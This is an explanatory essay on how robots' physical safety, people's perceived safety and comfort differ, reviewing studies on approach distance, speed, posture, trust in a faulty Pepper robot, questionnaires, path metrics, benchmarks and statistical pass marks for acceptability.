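The cleaning robots at the airport mostly avoided collisions, so an engineer could call them safe. But a mother who has to pull her child out of a robot's path may not feel safe, and a passenger who does feel safe can still be annoyed.

Physical safety means keeping the chance and severity of injury within stated limits. Perceived safety is how safe people feel near a machine, and comfort is the absence of annoyance and stress. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, express one part of physical safety as a margin:

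$$\rho_F = 1 - \frac{F}{F_{\max}}$$

The safety margin is 1 − F/F_max, where F is the force of the robot's contact with a person and F_max is the largest acceptable force for that person in that setting. A contact at a quarter of the limit has a margin of 0.75, and one that exceeds the limit has a negative margin. The calculation doesn't include how safe the person feels, so someone can feel unsafe during a contact within the limit or feel safe during one that exceeds it.

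| | People feel safe | People feel unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Physically safe** | A slow delivery robot that moves aside long before it reaches a pedestrian | A four-legged robot that stands tall with its arm raised, but moves slowly and keeps clear of people |
| **Physically dangerous** | A plush home robot whose arm can still hit hard | An unfenced industrial arm that suddenly swings a heavy part past someone's head |

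Control engineers mostly try to make robots physically safer. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot arm that adjusts its safety margin based on how uncertain it is about where a person's hand will move. The method cut intrusions into the safety zone about tenfold, but its developers did not measure whether people felt any safer.

Researchers who measure feelings often mix fear with discomfort. *Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024) uses a common definition of perceived safety that includes comfort. *Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios* (Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues) defines discomfort as unpleasant arousal related to anxiety and fear, which leaves out mere annoyance.

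### Distance and reach

Roboticists took their first figures for comfortable distance from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who studied how far apart people stand. Hall's intimate zone extends about 0.45 metres from the body, the personal zone to about 1.2 metres and the social zone to about 3.6 metres, with public space beyond that. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) points out that many robot studies still use these zones, although they describe encounters between humans and the boundaries differ when one party is a robot.

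In robot experiments, the distance people find comfortable varies with the encounter. In a 2006 study cited by Jafari and colleagues, a robot passed people at a sideways distance of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 metres, and most people were happiest with 0.4. In Jafari and colleagues' own hallway experiment, comfort rose steeply when the closest distance between robot and person was around 0.5 metres, then levelled off at greater distances.

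Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, found that the comfortable distance can also change when the same robot holds its arms differently. A humanoid 1.18 metres tall walked towards each of 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second, starting 3.5 metres away. Each person pressed a mouse button to stop it at the closest distance they still found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, and each person saw all four in both a narrow room and one twice as wide.

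| Forward reach of the arms | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Distance acceptable in 80% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

These distances run from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so part of the increase is the length of the arms. When the arms reached 45 centimetres forward, people stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres further away on average, so they let the hands come closer than they had let the torso. But the distance acceptable in 80% of trials grew by 59 centimetres, so the more cautious participants seem to have wanted extra room beyond the robot's reach. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether people were judging by the torso, the hands or the whole posture.

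They then calculated what a robot could do with this information. Suppose it needs to get within 1.10 metres of someone and accepts at most a 20% chance that the person will stop it. With its arms out, it has to halt at 1.47 metres. If it lowers its arms there, it can continue to 1.10 metres with an estimated 8% chance of being stopped, compared with 36% if it had kept them out. Here the robot has to keep the person comfortable to complete its task, because an uncomfortable person can stop it. A bystander usually has no stop button, so the robot can finish its task even if they are uncomfortable.

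The narrow room did not significantly change where people stopped the robot, but it slightly lowered their comfort ratings. Their pupils were also wider there, which can indicate arousal or mental effort, and 36 of the 41 participants said they felt more constrained by the robot's closeness in that room. A planner based only on stopping distance would not account for these effects.

### Speed, smoothness and noise

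Jafari and colleagues had 32 people walk towards a wheeled robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. The robot moved at 1.4 metres per second for half of them and at 2.8 for the rest. An operator drove it by remote control, although the participants believed it was driving itself. Average comfort on a five-point scale was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. (The scale ran from "most dangerous" to "most comfortable", so it combined perceived safety with comfort.)

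Comfort correlated most strongly with the shortest projected time to collision, meaning the time left before the robot and the person would collide if both kept their current velocity. The correlations with closest distance and speed were slightly weaker, and all three were modest. How sharply the robot curved had no significant relationship with comfort. But when Jafari and colleagues used a single measurement to predict whether a person would be comfortable, 57% of predictions from closest distance were correct, compared with 50% from time to collision. They suggest that their hand-picked cut-off for time to collision may explain its lower score.

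Jafari and colleagues also combined six measurements into a comfort predictor that a robot could use when choosing a path. They report that the odds of a person being comfortable were 3.67 times as high when the predictor indicated comfort as when it did not. But the predictor was right in only 96 of 145 encounters, and always guessing "comfortable" would have been right in 95. It also classed 18 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters as comfortable. The researchers chose its thresholds using the same data, so it would probably do worse with new people.

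A robot that slows down near people to avoid making them uncomfortable can still give a bad impression. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), people rated a factory robot as more hesitant, weaker and rougher when it slowed down while avoiding a person, although a hesitant robot is not necessarily frightening. Participants' workload did not change, and the distance the robot kept had no strong effect on most of the ratings.

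Sudden manoeuvres are more clearly a problem. In Shiba and colleagues' pilot for their apartment-building robot, people felt less safe when it dodged abruptly at 2 or 4 metres. Several people who met Hashimoto and colleagues' four-legged robot likewise complained about last-moment changes of posture, and one felt less comfortable near it after it seemed to stumble.

The evidence about noise is thinner. When Gao and colleagues asked what had influenced the decision to stop the humanoid, 29 of the 41 participants chose the sound of its approach, fewer than chose distance (39) or speed (35). The study did not vary the sound, so these answers show that people noticed it but not how much a quieter robot would have helped.

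### Not knowing what the robot will do

People generally dislike robots approaching from behind, and they also dislike fast robots. Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues suggest that both dislikes come from uncertainty about what the robot will do. A person can't see a robot behind them and has little time to predict how a fast one will move.

To test the importance of uncertainty, the researchers seated 21 people at a table with a robot arm. Once a second, each person slid a stylus from a starting point to a line 15 centimetres away, while the robot moved a padded cardboard stick back and forth across the table. They measured how far people's hands swerved to the side and treated this as a sign of discomfort.

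They compared four possible causes: how near the robot came on average, its average speed, the range of its movement, and uncertainty about how near it would come. Let m_j be the robot's nearest distance to the person's normal hand path in trial j. The discomfort δ that two of the models predict for trial k is

$$\delta_k^{\text{proximity}} = \gamma\left(1-\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{j<k}(m_j)}{\rho}\right), \qquad \delta_k^{\text{uncertainty}} = \gamma'\,\operatorname{SD}_{j<k}(m_j)$$

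Here ρ scales the average distance to between 0 and 1, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the nearest distance has varied so far. The constants γ and γ′ are unknown, so the models can only rank robot movements by how much discomfort they will cause, not predict the amount.

In the regular one of the robot's three movement patterns, it came right up to the person's normal hand path every time. In the other two, its nearest distance varied, by up to 40 millimetres in one and 80 in the other. The regular pattern therefore brought the robot closest on average and had the highest average speed, so the proximity and speed models predicted that it would cause the most discomfort. The range was the same in all three patterns, so the range model predicted no difference. Only the uncertainty model predicted more discomfort as the movement became more variable.

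People swerved by an average of 41 millimetres for the regular robot, 53 for the moderately variable one and 60 for the most variable one. This order matches the uncertainty model, but only the difference between the regular and most variable robots was significant in pairwise comparisons. The analysis included only 18 people.

The experiment provides good evidence that irregular movement leads people to keep further away, but weaker evidence that it makes them feel worse. Ratings of anxiety, happiness and control did not differ significantly between the patterns, and recordings of muscle activity and pulse showed no consistent trend. Swerving correlated only weakly with anxiety (r = 0.24, or about 6% of the variation). It may not reflect discomfort, since even a calm person would be wise to give an erratic obstacle more room.

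Reducing uncertainty about a robot's goal doesn't necessarily make people feel safer either. In the tea-order experiment described earlier, legible motion let people identify the right cup sooner, but they felt no safer with it than with predictable motion. The difference may be due to the stakes, since not knowing which cup a robot will fetch wastes time, while not knowing where a moving stick will be next can lead to a collision.

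### Standing tall or crouching

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the effect of posture using Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In the "dominant" version, Spot trotted with its legs extended and its arm raised. In the "submissive" version, it crawled with its legs bent and its arm pulled in. Both versions had a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second and the same half-metre setting for avoiding obstacles. Twenty-one people each met the robot 32 times, 16 times head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide and 16 times at a crossing.

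On a five-point scale of perceived safety, the submissive robot averaged 3.5 and the dominant one 3.2. The difference is small but statistically significant. Of the 21 participants, 11 described the dominant version more negatively, using words such as "scary", "rude" and "arrogant". Some took the gripper at the end of its arm for a face and felt that the robot was looking them in the eye.

The robot's posture did not significantly change how people walked. They kept a similar distance from both versions in the corridor, and usually reached the crossing first whichever version they met. The corridor may have been too narrow for fear to affect their distance much. The comparison also doesn't isolate posture, because the two versions walked differently, and one participant thought the crouching robot was slower.

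The crouch did not reassure everyone. One participant thought of an animal stalking its prey and expected the robot to pounce. The same posture can therefore seem cautious to one bystander and threatening to another, much as people disagreed about which path a robot arm would take.

### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

A friendly manner can also raise people's expectations of how a robot will behave. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues studied this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction* (*Science Robotics*, 2026). According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, while the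 rest heard the same script from a Pepper that stayed still.

Each man chatted with the robot Pepper, chose a survival item for a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper then argued for a different item and criticized the ranking, and the researchers counted how often he changed his mind. After two faultless rounds, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its choices illogically, none of which could injure anyone.

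Once the errors began, Pepper's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half, and their trust dropped sharply whether or not the robot was expressive. Brain activity, measured with a sensor on the forehead, differed between the groups. With the expressive robot, it rose in two regions at the front of the brain that people use to notice broken expectations and to work out what others intend. In exploratory analyses, closer coordination between these regions predicted higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, which in turn predicted lower trust and less willingness to take the robot's advice. The researchers think that people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's errors as glitches. They link oxytocin, which is best known for its role in bonding, to wariness in this case.

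Published accounts disagree about whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), four of whom worked on the study, report only that errors damaged trust in both versions of the robot and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded. The errors always came in the last round, so some of the decline may be due to tiredness, though that wouldn't explain the difference between the groups. All the participants were young men and met the same model of robot.

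### Perceptual alignment

De Visser, one of the Pepper researchers, concludes that trust "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized". Pagliarani and colleagues apply a similar principle, which they call perceptual alignment, to robots in general. It means that people's beliefs about what a robot can do match what it can actually do. This covers its strength, reliability, sensing range and ability to limit contact force. Pagliarani and colleagues also include feelings, because a soft surface or smooth movement affects both what people believe about a robot and how comfortable they are near it.

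People who overestimate a robot may rely on it when they shouldn't. For example, people tend to see soft robots as gentle, though a soft arm can still cause injury if it moves fast, has a hard or narrow point of contact, or releases energy stored in its stretched material. In a caregiving study that Pagliarani and colleagues cite, one brief interaction with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. Manufacturers can also use large eyes and plush surfaces to win trust before anyone has seen what a robot can do.

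People who underestimate a robot avoid it, so they never find out they were wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues consider this the less serious error because it usually wastes a useful machine, whereas overestimating a robot can lead to unexpected contact. It is important to specify which ability someone has misjudged, because a patient who is afraid of a careful robot may be right about its strength and underestimate only its ability to control that strength.

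Pagliarani and colleagues propose measuring alignment by asking people to estimate a robot's limits and subtracting the measured values from their estimates. Suppose a robot completes 80% of its handovers. Someone who expects 95% overestimates it by 15 percentage points, and someone who expects 65% underestimates it by the same amount. Their signed errors average to zero even though both people are wrong, which is one reason to report overestimates and underestimates separately, as Pagliarani and colleagues recommend. They also propose recording what people do, such as pulling away or overriding the robot, because behaviour often differs from stated attitudes.

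Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a humanoid with soft arms that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. Researchers would compare the force the patient expects with the force the arm applies, and note whether the patient shows discomfort or pulls away. If the patient overestimated the risk, the researchers could offer a demonstration. Pagliarani and colleagues have not yet tested whether using this framework improves people's judgement. The framework is easier to apply to patients and owners than to bystanders, who don't get an introductory session. For bystanders, they suggest standard signals, like traffic signals, that show what a robot can and can't do. People could learn these once and recognize them on any robot.

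### When discomfort is worth listening to

Making people comfortable around a dangerous robot can put them at greater risk. The people in Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues' experiment kept their hands further from the stick when it moved less regularly. A gentler-looking robot that moved just as erratically might have led them to reach closer.

Engineers can decide what to change by asking whether people would still be uncomfortable if they had accurate information about the robot. Someone nervous about Spot's raised arm might relax on learning that the robot has the same speed limit and clearance when it crouches. If so, a different posture or a short explanation would help without hiding anything. But if a robot arm occasionally lunges, someone who knows this has good reason to be nervous, and the engineers should fix the lunging before they try to make the arm look friendlier.

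Experience can make people more uneasy for good reasons. People who had already met Spot in person rated it slightly less safe than people who knew it only from videos and photos (3.3 compared with 3.5), the opposite of what Hashimoto and colleagues expected. The groups had only 11 and 10 people, so this may not hold more widely. But some participants said that Spot's sudden or inconsistent movements had made them less confident, and promotional videos probably leave such movements out.

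Discomfort counts against a robot's acceptability even when it doesn't show that the robot is dangerous. People in Gao and colleagues' study felt more constrained in the narrow room, although the robot approached in the same way, and a harmless robot that blocks a doorway is still a nuisance.

Comfort can also grow when it shouldn't. Pagliarani and colleagues are particularly concerned about people who trust a robot more with each of many uneventful handovers while its parts wear out. Doubting a robot doesn't always stop people from obeying it, either. In another experiment the paper cites, participants obeyed irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy.

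## How acceptability is measured

Researchers have four main ways to measure how a robot's behaviour affects people. They can ask people, watch what they do, record how their bodies react, or compute a score from the paths that the robot and the people took. Acceptability is a judgement, so only asking measures it directly. The other three methods need a further argument to connect their results to what people think. Different methods can also give conflicting results. For example, people may obey a visibly faulty robot while rating it untrustworthy, and a study that records only their behaviour or only their ratings will miss the conflict.

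### Questionnaires

In most robotics questionnaires, people respond to a list of words or statements, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and researchers average the answers to items meant to measure the same thing. They first reverse the scores of any items that point in the opposite direction from the rest, so an answer of *x* on a seven-point scale becomes 8 − *x*.

Many researchers use the Godspeed questionnaires, which date from 2009. People rate a robot on scales between pairs of words such as "dead" and "alive" or "awful" and "nice", which produces five scores: human likeness, animacy (how alive the robot seems), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng point out in *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction* that correlations among the first four scores range from 0.69 to 0.89. A robot that people like therefore also tends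 to be rated as more intelligent and more alive, and a researcher can't easily tell which impression came first.

The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), from 2017, is based on a statistical analysis of the Godspeed items. People rate how well 18 words, such as "competent" or "scary", fit the robot, and their ratings give scores for warmth, competence and discomfort. These three scores account for about 44% of the variation in people's answers, less than the 60% that Spatola and colleagues consider the minimum for a sound scale. The RoSAS developers also tested it on pictures of robots, so those tests did not cover physical encounters, such as having to move out of a robot's way.

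Both questionnaires measure impressions of the robot, but neither includes a question about whether its behavior is appropriate for the setting. Passengers could find the airport cleaning robot likeable and competent but still object to it stopping in front of the toilets.

Acceptance models instead try to predict whether people will use a machine. The oldest, the technology acceptance model (TAM), comes from research on office software in the 1980s. It explains people's intention to use a system by how useful and easy to use they expect it to be. Typical items cover whether the system would make respondents more effective at their job and be easy to learn. The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), from 2003, adds the influence of other people and the practical support available. The Almere model, from 2010, adapts this approach to older people and assistive robots.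 It adds enjoyment, trust and anxiety, with items on feelings such as fear of breaking something.

These models suit an owner or a patient, but someone walking past a cleaning robot has no intention of using it. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, faced this problem when they tested robots in a public library, a park and a station underpass in Germany. For the park robot, they planned to measure "existence acceptance", people's attitudes to a robot merely being there. After the second round of tests, their panel replaced this category with one on accessibility, so the public trial did not include the measure best suited to bystanders.

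The Theoretical Framework of Acceptability, which health researchers published in 2017, may be easier to adapt. It divides acceptability into seven parts:

- how people feel about a treatment
- how much effort it takes
- whether it fits their values
- whether they understand it
- what they have to give up for it
- whether they think it works
- whether they feel able to do what it requires

The framework is meant for people who give or receive health care, so using it for bystanders would be new. But several of its parts carry over well. A researcher could ask airport passengers how much trouble the robot caused them, and whether they thought it was fair that they had to step aside.

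*Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer scale that covers the ideas from the motion-planning research. The researchers wrote 64 statements about how well people understand a robot, then developed the scale with 1,223 participants, in English, German and Italian. They expected the statements to fall into four groups: what the robot is doing (legibility), why it is doing it (explainability), what it will do next (predictability), and the observer's overall picture of how it works. In the first experiment, 322 people looked at pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike, and kept 26 statements in three groups, which they called illegibility, explainability and predictability. The statements about legibility and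 the overall picture had merged into one group.

One questionnaire item on predictability is "It is difficult for me to tell what the robot will do next". Dragan and Srinivasa define predictability slightly differently, for an observer who already knows the robot's goal. A high predictability score on the questionnaire therefore doesn't show that a robot's paths are predictable in their sense.

During peer review, one reviewer suspected that the illegibility group was a product of wording, because nearly all its statements are negative and people often answer negative statements alike whatever they are about. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a model that sorted the statements by wording alone, and it fitted the answers poorly. They suggest that people notice when they can't understand a robot more readily than when they can. Another reviewer asked whether the scale was needed, since it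 correlates strongly with trust and with the UTAUT measures. The researchers replied that changing the robot's transparency had changed scores on their scale more than it changed trust or acceptance. They have not yet tested the scale on people in the same room as a robot.

The midpoint is ambiguous even on a good scale. Someone who answers 4 out of 7 may have no opinion about the robot, or may feel strongly both ways. Angelopoulos and colleagues kept the midpoint because people with mixed feelings tend to resent having to choose a side. But an average of 4 could come from a group that barely noticed the robot or from one that was deeply divided about it.

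### What people do

Earlier experiments recorded how far people swerved from a moving stick, where they stopped an approaching humanoid and how often they took over from a robot arm. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend counting how often people pull away or override the robot, and measuring how accurately they anticipate its next action. Dividing the counts by the number of interactions gives rates, so 6 interventions in 40 handovers is 15%.

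Memmesheimer and colleagues planned to measure three things from video of the station underpass: how long people took to adjust when their path conflicted with the robot's, how long the conflict lasted, and how long they took to walk through compared with a normal crossing. If a stretch usually takes 10 seconds and people need 11.5 with the robot there, the robot delays them by 15%. Avoidance is harder to interpret than delay. In the final underpass trial, many pedestrians kept away from the robot, partly because the organizers had marked off its workspace. In the park, most people also kept their distance and carried on with what they were doing, while a few stopped to take photographs. Those who kept their distance may have been uneasy, polite or uninterested.

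Compliance with a robot's requests is even harder to interpret as a measure of acceptability. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), people met a home companion robot that either did its tasks properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then made unusual requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice into a potted plant. People who met the faulty robot rated it significantly less reliable and less trustworthy than people who met the working one did, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on the request itself, particularly on whether its effects could be undone.

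A researcher who counted only obeyed requests would have concluded that the faults made little difference. Participants may have obeyed because they trusted the people running the experiment to let nothing bad happen. A very small student replication by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, hints at this. People who had met a faulty robot often looked to the researchers for confirmation before doing something risky. Many hesitated to throw away a full bottle of dish soap, for example. The sample was too small to settle anything about trust, but people using a robot at home have no researcher to check with.

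People may also go along with a robot out of kindness. In a game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, players picked up bricks of different values. At the start, they could see a brick of the highest possible value, while a second one was hidden. When a humanoid robot pointed to the hidden brick, about 30% took it instead of the one they could see. The paper suggests that they trusted the robot too much or were trying to be nice to it.

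In both experiments, people's behaviour showed that they accepted the robot, but not necessarily what they thought of it. Refusals and interventions are probably better evidence of opinion, since few people bother to stop a robot they are happy with. Even so, Wang and colleagues' participants often interrupted a competent robot arm that was about to get the right answer.

### Bodily signals

Researchers measure skin conductance by passing a weak current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers or palm. People sweat slightly when something arouses them, and damp skin conducts the current more easily. The researchers subtract each person's resting level, then average the result or count the brief rises that follow an event by a few seconds.

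Heart rate is simple to record, but many studies of stress use its variability instead. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the times between successive heartbeats, a common score is the root mean square of the successive differences:

$$\text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(R_{i+1}-R_i)^2}$$

Heartbeat intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds give a heart-rate variability score of about 54, while 800, 810, 800 and 810 give 10. Real recordings last several minutes. Stress tends to make the intervals more even, so researchers usually take a lower score as a sign of more stress. Spatola and colleagues cite an experiment in which people working close to a robot showed less stress by this measure when the robot's movements had a smoother, more human-like speed profile.

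Physiological signals are hard to fake and don't depend on anyone's choice of words, but they mostly show how aroused people are, not whether they like what is happening. A child who is thrilled by a robot and one who is scared of it may both have sweaty palms. Walking, warm rooms and coffee also affect the readings, which is a particular problem in studies of pedestrians. Even Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues' seated participants showed no consistent trend in pulse or muscle activity. Sensors are also impractical for studying bystanders, because people who have agreed to wear electrodes are no longer ordinary passers-by.

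### Scores computed from paths

If cameras or laser sensors have tracked everyone's position, a computer can score an encounter without anyone answering a question. The simplest scores are the distance to the nearest person and the share of time the robot spends in each of Hall's zones. Time to collision divides the remaining gap by the speed at which it is closing, so two people 3 metres apart who approach each other at 1.5 metres per second have 2 seconds left. This measure can miss unpleasant encounters, such as a robot passing 10 centimetres from someone's elbow on a parallel path, because the two are not on course to collide.

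"Social work" is more elaborate. It comes from the social force model, a 1995 model of crowds that treats walkers as if forces pulled them towards their goals and pushed them away from walls and other people. The score is

$$SW = W_r + \sum_i W_{p,i}$$

W_r adds up the sizes of the forces that people and obstacles exert on the robot at each moment of the run. W_{p,i} does the same for the force that the robot exerts on person i, for people within 5 metres. Dividing their sum by the run's duration gives social work per second, and a lower figure should mean that the robot disturbed people less. Unlike responsibility, which measures who gave way in a corridor, social work combines the forces on the robot with those on people.

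In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) checked whether such scores match people's opinions. They recorded three runs of a wheeled robot among people in each of eight situations, such as passing, overtaking and crossing. Seventy people in Italy, Spain and France watched the 24 runs as animations seen from above and rated the robot's friendliness, smoothness, unobtrusiveness and ability to avoid people in good time. The researchers compared these ratings with eleven computed scores.

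The average distance to the nearest person and the time spent in the intimate zone were among the best scores, correlating fairly well with the ratings. Social work, which combines distance with speed and direction, was not among them. The total amount of turning, which engineers would normally use to measure smoothness, didn't match ratings of smoothness either. Only the time the robot took to reach its goal correlated well enough with those ratings.

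The researchers also sorted the runs into two groups, once by people's ratings and once by the computed scores, and checked how closely the groupings agreed. Their index is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. It was −0.04 with all eleven scores and 0.54 with the best selection of five. But they found that selection by trying all 2,047 possible combinations on the same 24 runs. Some combinations were bound to fit well by luck, so the index would probably be lower on new runs.

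### Two benchmarks that combine measures

*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from people who had been in the room with the robot, because people watching an animation have no robot coming towards them. The benchmark compares eight controllers on the same robot in eight situations, with five runs of each combination, or 320 runs in total. Thirty volunteers rated the robot's safety, friendliness, naturalness and avoidance of people from 1 to 5, without knowing which controller it was using.

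The most informative situation is a tight turn into a passage that someone else is leaving. The table shows two kinds of controller, each in a plain version and a version designed to reduce social work. The dynamic window approach (DWA) picks the best speed and turn for the next moment, while model predictive path integral control (MPPI) simulates many possible movements further ahead.

| Controller | Runs completed | Average distance to nearest person | Social work per second | Overall rating |
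|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 3 of 5 | 0.50 m | 5.99 | 3.85 |
| MPPI reducing social work | 5 of 5 | 0.52 m | 3.75 | 3.80 |
| DWA | 5 of 5 | 0.36 m | 4.84 | 2.70 |
| DWA reducing social work | 1 of 5 | 0.83 m | 3.04 | 2.38 |

The last controller has the best distance and social work scores of all eight but the worst rating. It was so cautious that it tended to stop halfway round the corner just as the pedestrian appeared, and people gave its movement 1 out of 5 for naturalness. The highest-rated controller failed to finish two of its five runs, while one that always finished was rated more than a point lower. In the simpler passing situation, six of the eight controllers completed every run, yet their ratings ranged from 1.75 to 3.85. At least in these runs, the researchers could infer little about what people thought of the robot from whether it completed its task.

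With only five runs per combination, most of these differences could be due to chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Trepella and colleagues found a significant difference in only one of the ratings. In the tight turn, people thought the over-cautious robot moved less naturally than both MPPI versions in the table. The volunteers were also a narrow group. All were between 20 and 40, 76% were men, and most already knew something about robots.

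The overall rating is the plain average of the four others, so it too can hide large differences among them. In one crossing situation, the same cautious controller scored 4.1 for safety and 1.3 for naturalness. Its overall rating of 3.15 was almost the same as that of a controller with no score below 2.5, although an engineer would need to fix quite different things in the two controllers.

Memmesheimer and colleagues' panel assessed task fulfilment, interaction quality, safety and economic viability separately instead of giving a single total. The researchers treat safety as mandatory and set pass or fail tests for it in advance. For example, the park robot had to stop when someone pressed its emergency button, and testers checked whether its camera could detect standing and squatting dummies of a five-year-old child. The camera missed a thin chrome tube that stood in for the leg of a charcoal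 grill. For interaction quality, panel members gave each category up to ten points and then reconciled their ratings in discussion.

In the library task, a Pepper robot recommended a book in conversation. The panel scored each step from 0 to 5 and weighted the introduction at 10%, the recommendation at 60%, the farewell at 10% and the general functions at 20%. The result rose from 35.7% in the laboratory to 43.2% in the city library in Duisburg, but each figure comes from a single conversation. In the library conversation, the robot gave the visitor the information they asked for about the book but never told them where to find it, which most visitors would presumably mind more than its failure to say goodbye.

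The park trial in Munich shows how a task score can penalize considerate behaviour. On the first run, the robot missed 7 of the 23 pieces of litter the panel had put down, mostly because it steered around people and so skipped the ground near them. On the second run, on gravel and with nobody in its way, it collected all 15. The robot did worse at picking up litter when it gave people room, but if the specification is to clean a park that people are using, those misses are partly a sign that it was doing the job properly.

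In these trials, only panels of four to seven experts filled in questionnaires, not passers-by or spontaneous library users. The experts noticed problems, such as a robot that sometimes looked at bystanders instead of the person it was talking to. They also worried that the underpass robot's lights, icons, projections and speech could be too much in a confined space, although some pedestrians might need them. But unlike commuters, experts who come to test a robot know what it is and have chosen to be near it, and these differences matter when measuring acceptability.

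### Using language models to test robots

Asking hundreds of people about every new version of a robot would be slow, so researchers want a model that predicts people's answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends using scores learned from human data to improve a robot's behaviour, or as an acceptance test before the software runs on a real robot. It also recommends using validated surveys to judge the robot's social behaviour once the system is reliable enough.

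*SocRATES* (Marpally, Goyal and Soh, 2024) uses language models to write the scenarios for testing robots. A researcher provides a labelled map, a setting such as a quiet old people's home, and a task such as delivering coffee. The model writes a scenario with paths and behaviour for the simulated people, and describes how the robot ought to behave, which serves as the standard for evaluation. In tests, 73% of scenarios were usable at the first attempt when the researcher supplied a rough outline, and 55% without one. Newer models would probably do better. People still did the rating when the study compared three navigation methods.

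In this arrangement people make the final judgement, but the model has a good deal of influence over what they judge. If the model doesn't include a person with a white cane, nobody will see how the robot treats one. The written standard is also a guess about what people want, and someone would have to check it with the residents of an actual old people's home.

A model that replaced human raters would have to predict the answers of people whose ratings it had never seen. Its accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the most common answer and that of asking one other person. Jafari and colleagues' comfort predictor, which barely beat always guessing "comfortable", shows why the first comparison is necessary. A model could also predict average ratings very well and still miss the few people who are frightened, because they hardly affect the average.

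### From a measure to a pass mark

To decide whether a robot is acceptable, someone has to turn a measurement into a requirement. The engineering association IEEE has done this for transparency, which can sound just as vague. *IEEE P7001* describes a proposed standard with levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including end users and accident investigators. Every level above 0 has a written requirement that a system either meets or fails. An equivalent rule for acceptability might be that no more than 1% of adults using a certain corridor are alarmed when they first meet the robot.

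Suppose that researchers count people as alarmed if they jump back or report afterwards that the robot frightened them. They test 45 people, as many as took part in each of the Michigan hallway studies, and nobody is alarmed. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance that 45 randomly chosen people all stay calm is (1 − p)⁴⁵. The researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is therefore

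$$(1-p)^{45}=0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/45}\approx 0.064$$

Up to about 6.4% of people could be alarmed, or as many as 128 a day if the robot passes 2,000 people daily. With 20 participants, a common number in robot studies, the upper limit would be about 14%. To bring it down to 1%, the researchers need 299 participants with no alarms, or 473 with one alarm.

Testing the same people repeatedly doesn't make up for a small sample. Hashimoto and colleagues' 21 participants met a four-legged robot 672 times in total, or 32 times each, but repeated calm reactions from someone who is never afraid of robots add little evidence about how other people would react.

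The calculation also assumes that the participants are a random sample of those who will meet the robot. Most studies recruit whoever is available, which can shift the results considerably. In the experiments reported in *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, people expressed trust in the robot in 86% of responses when they met it live and 73% when they watched it on video. Older adults expressed trust in 83% of responses and younger adults in 76%. A manufacturer could raise its measured trust by more than ten points by choosing a live demonstration over a video.

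Even a random sample can easily miss a small group. If 2% of the people in a building are blind, there is a 40% chance that a random sample of 45 will include none of them. The robot could then pass even if it alarms every blind person it meets. To protect such a group, testers need to recruit its members deliberately and apply the pass mark to them separately. Using the same 1% limit for them takes another 299 people from the group.

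A pass mark based on averages has a similar weakness. Suppose ten people rate each of two robots from 1 to 5. The first robot gets five 3s and five 4s, for an average of 3.5. The second gets nine 4s and a 1, for an average of 3.7. The second robot has the higher average, but the first does better if the test uses the lowest rating. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly suggest that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. Neither rule suits every case. A robot should not be banned from a corridor just because one person in ten finds it ugly, but there is good reason to ban it if one in ten is afraid to walk there.

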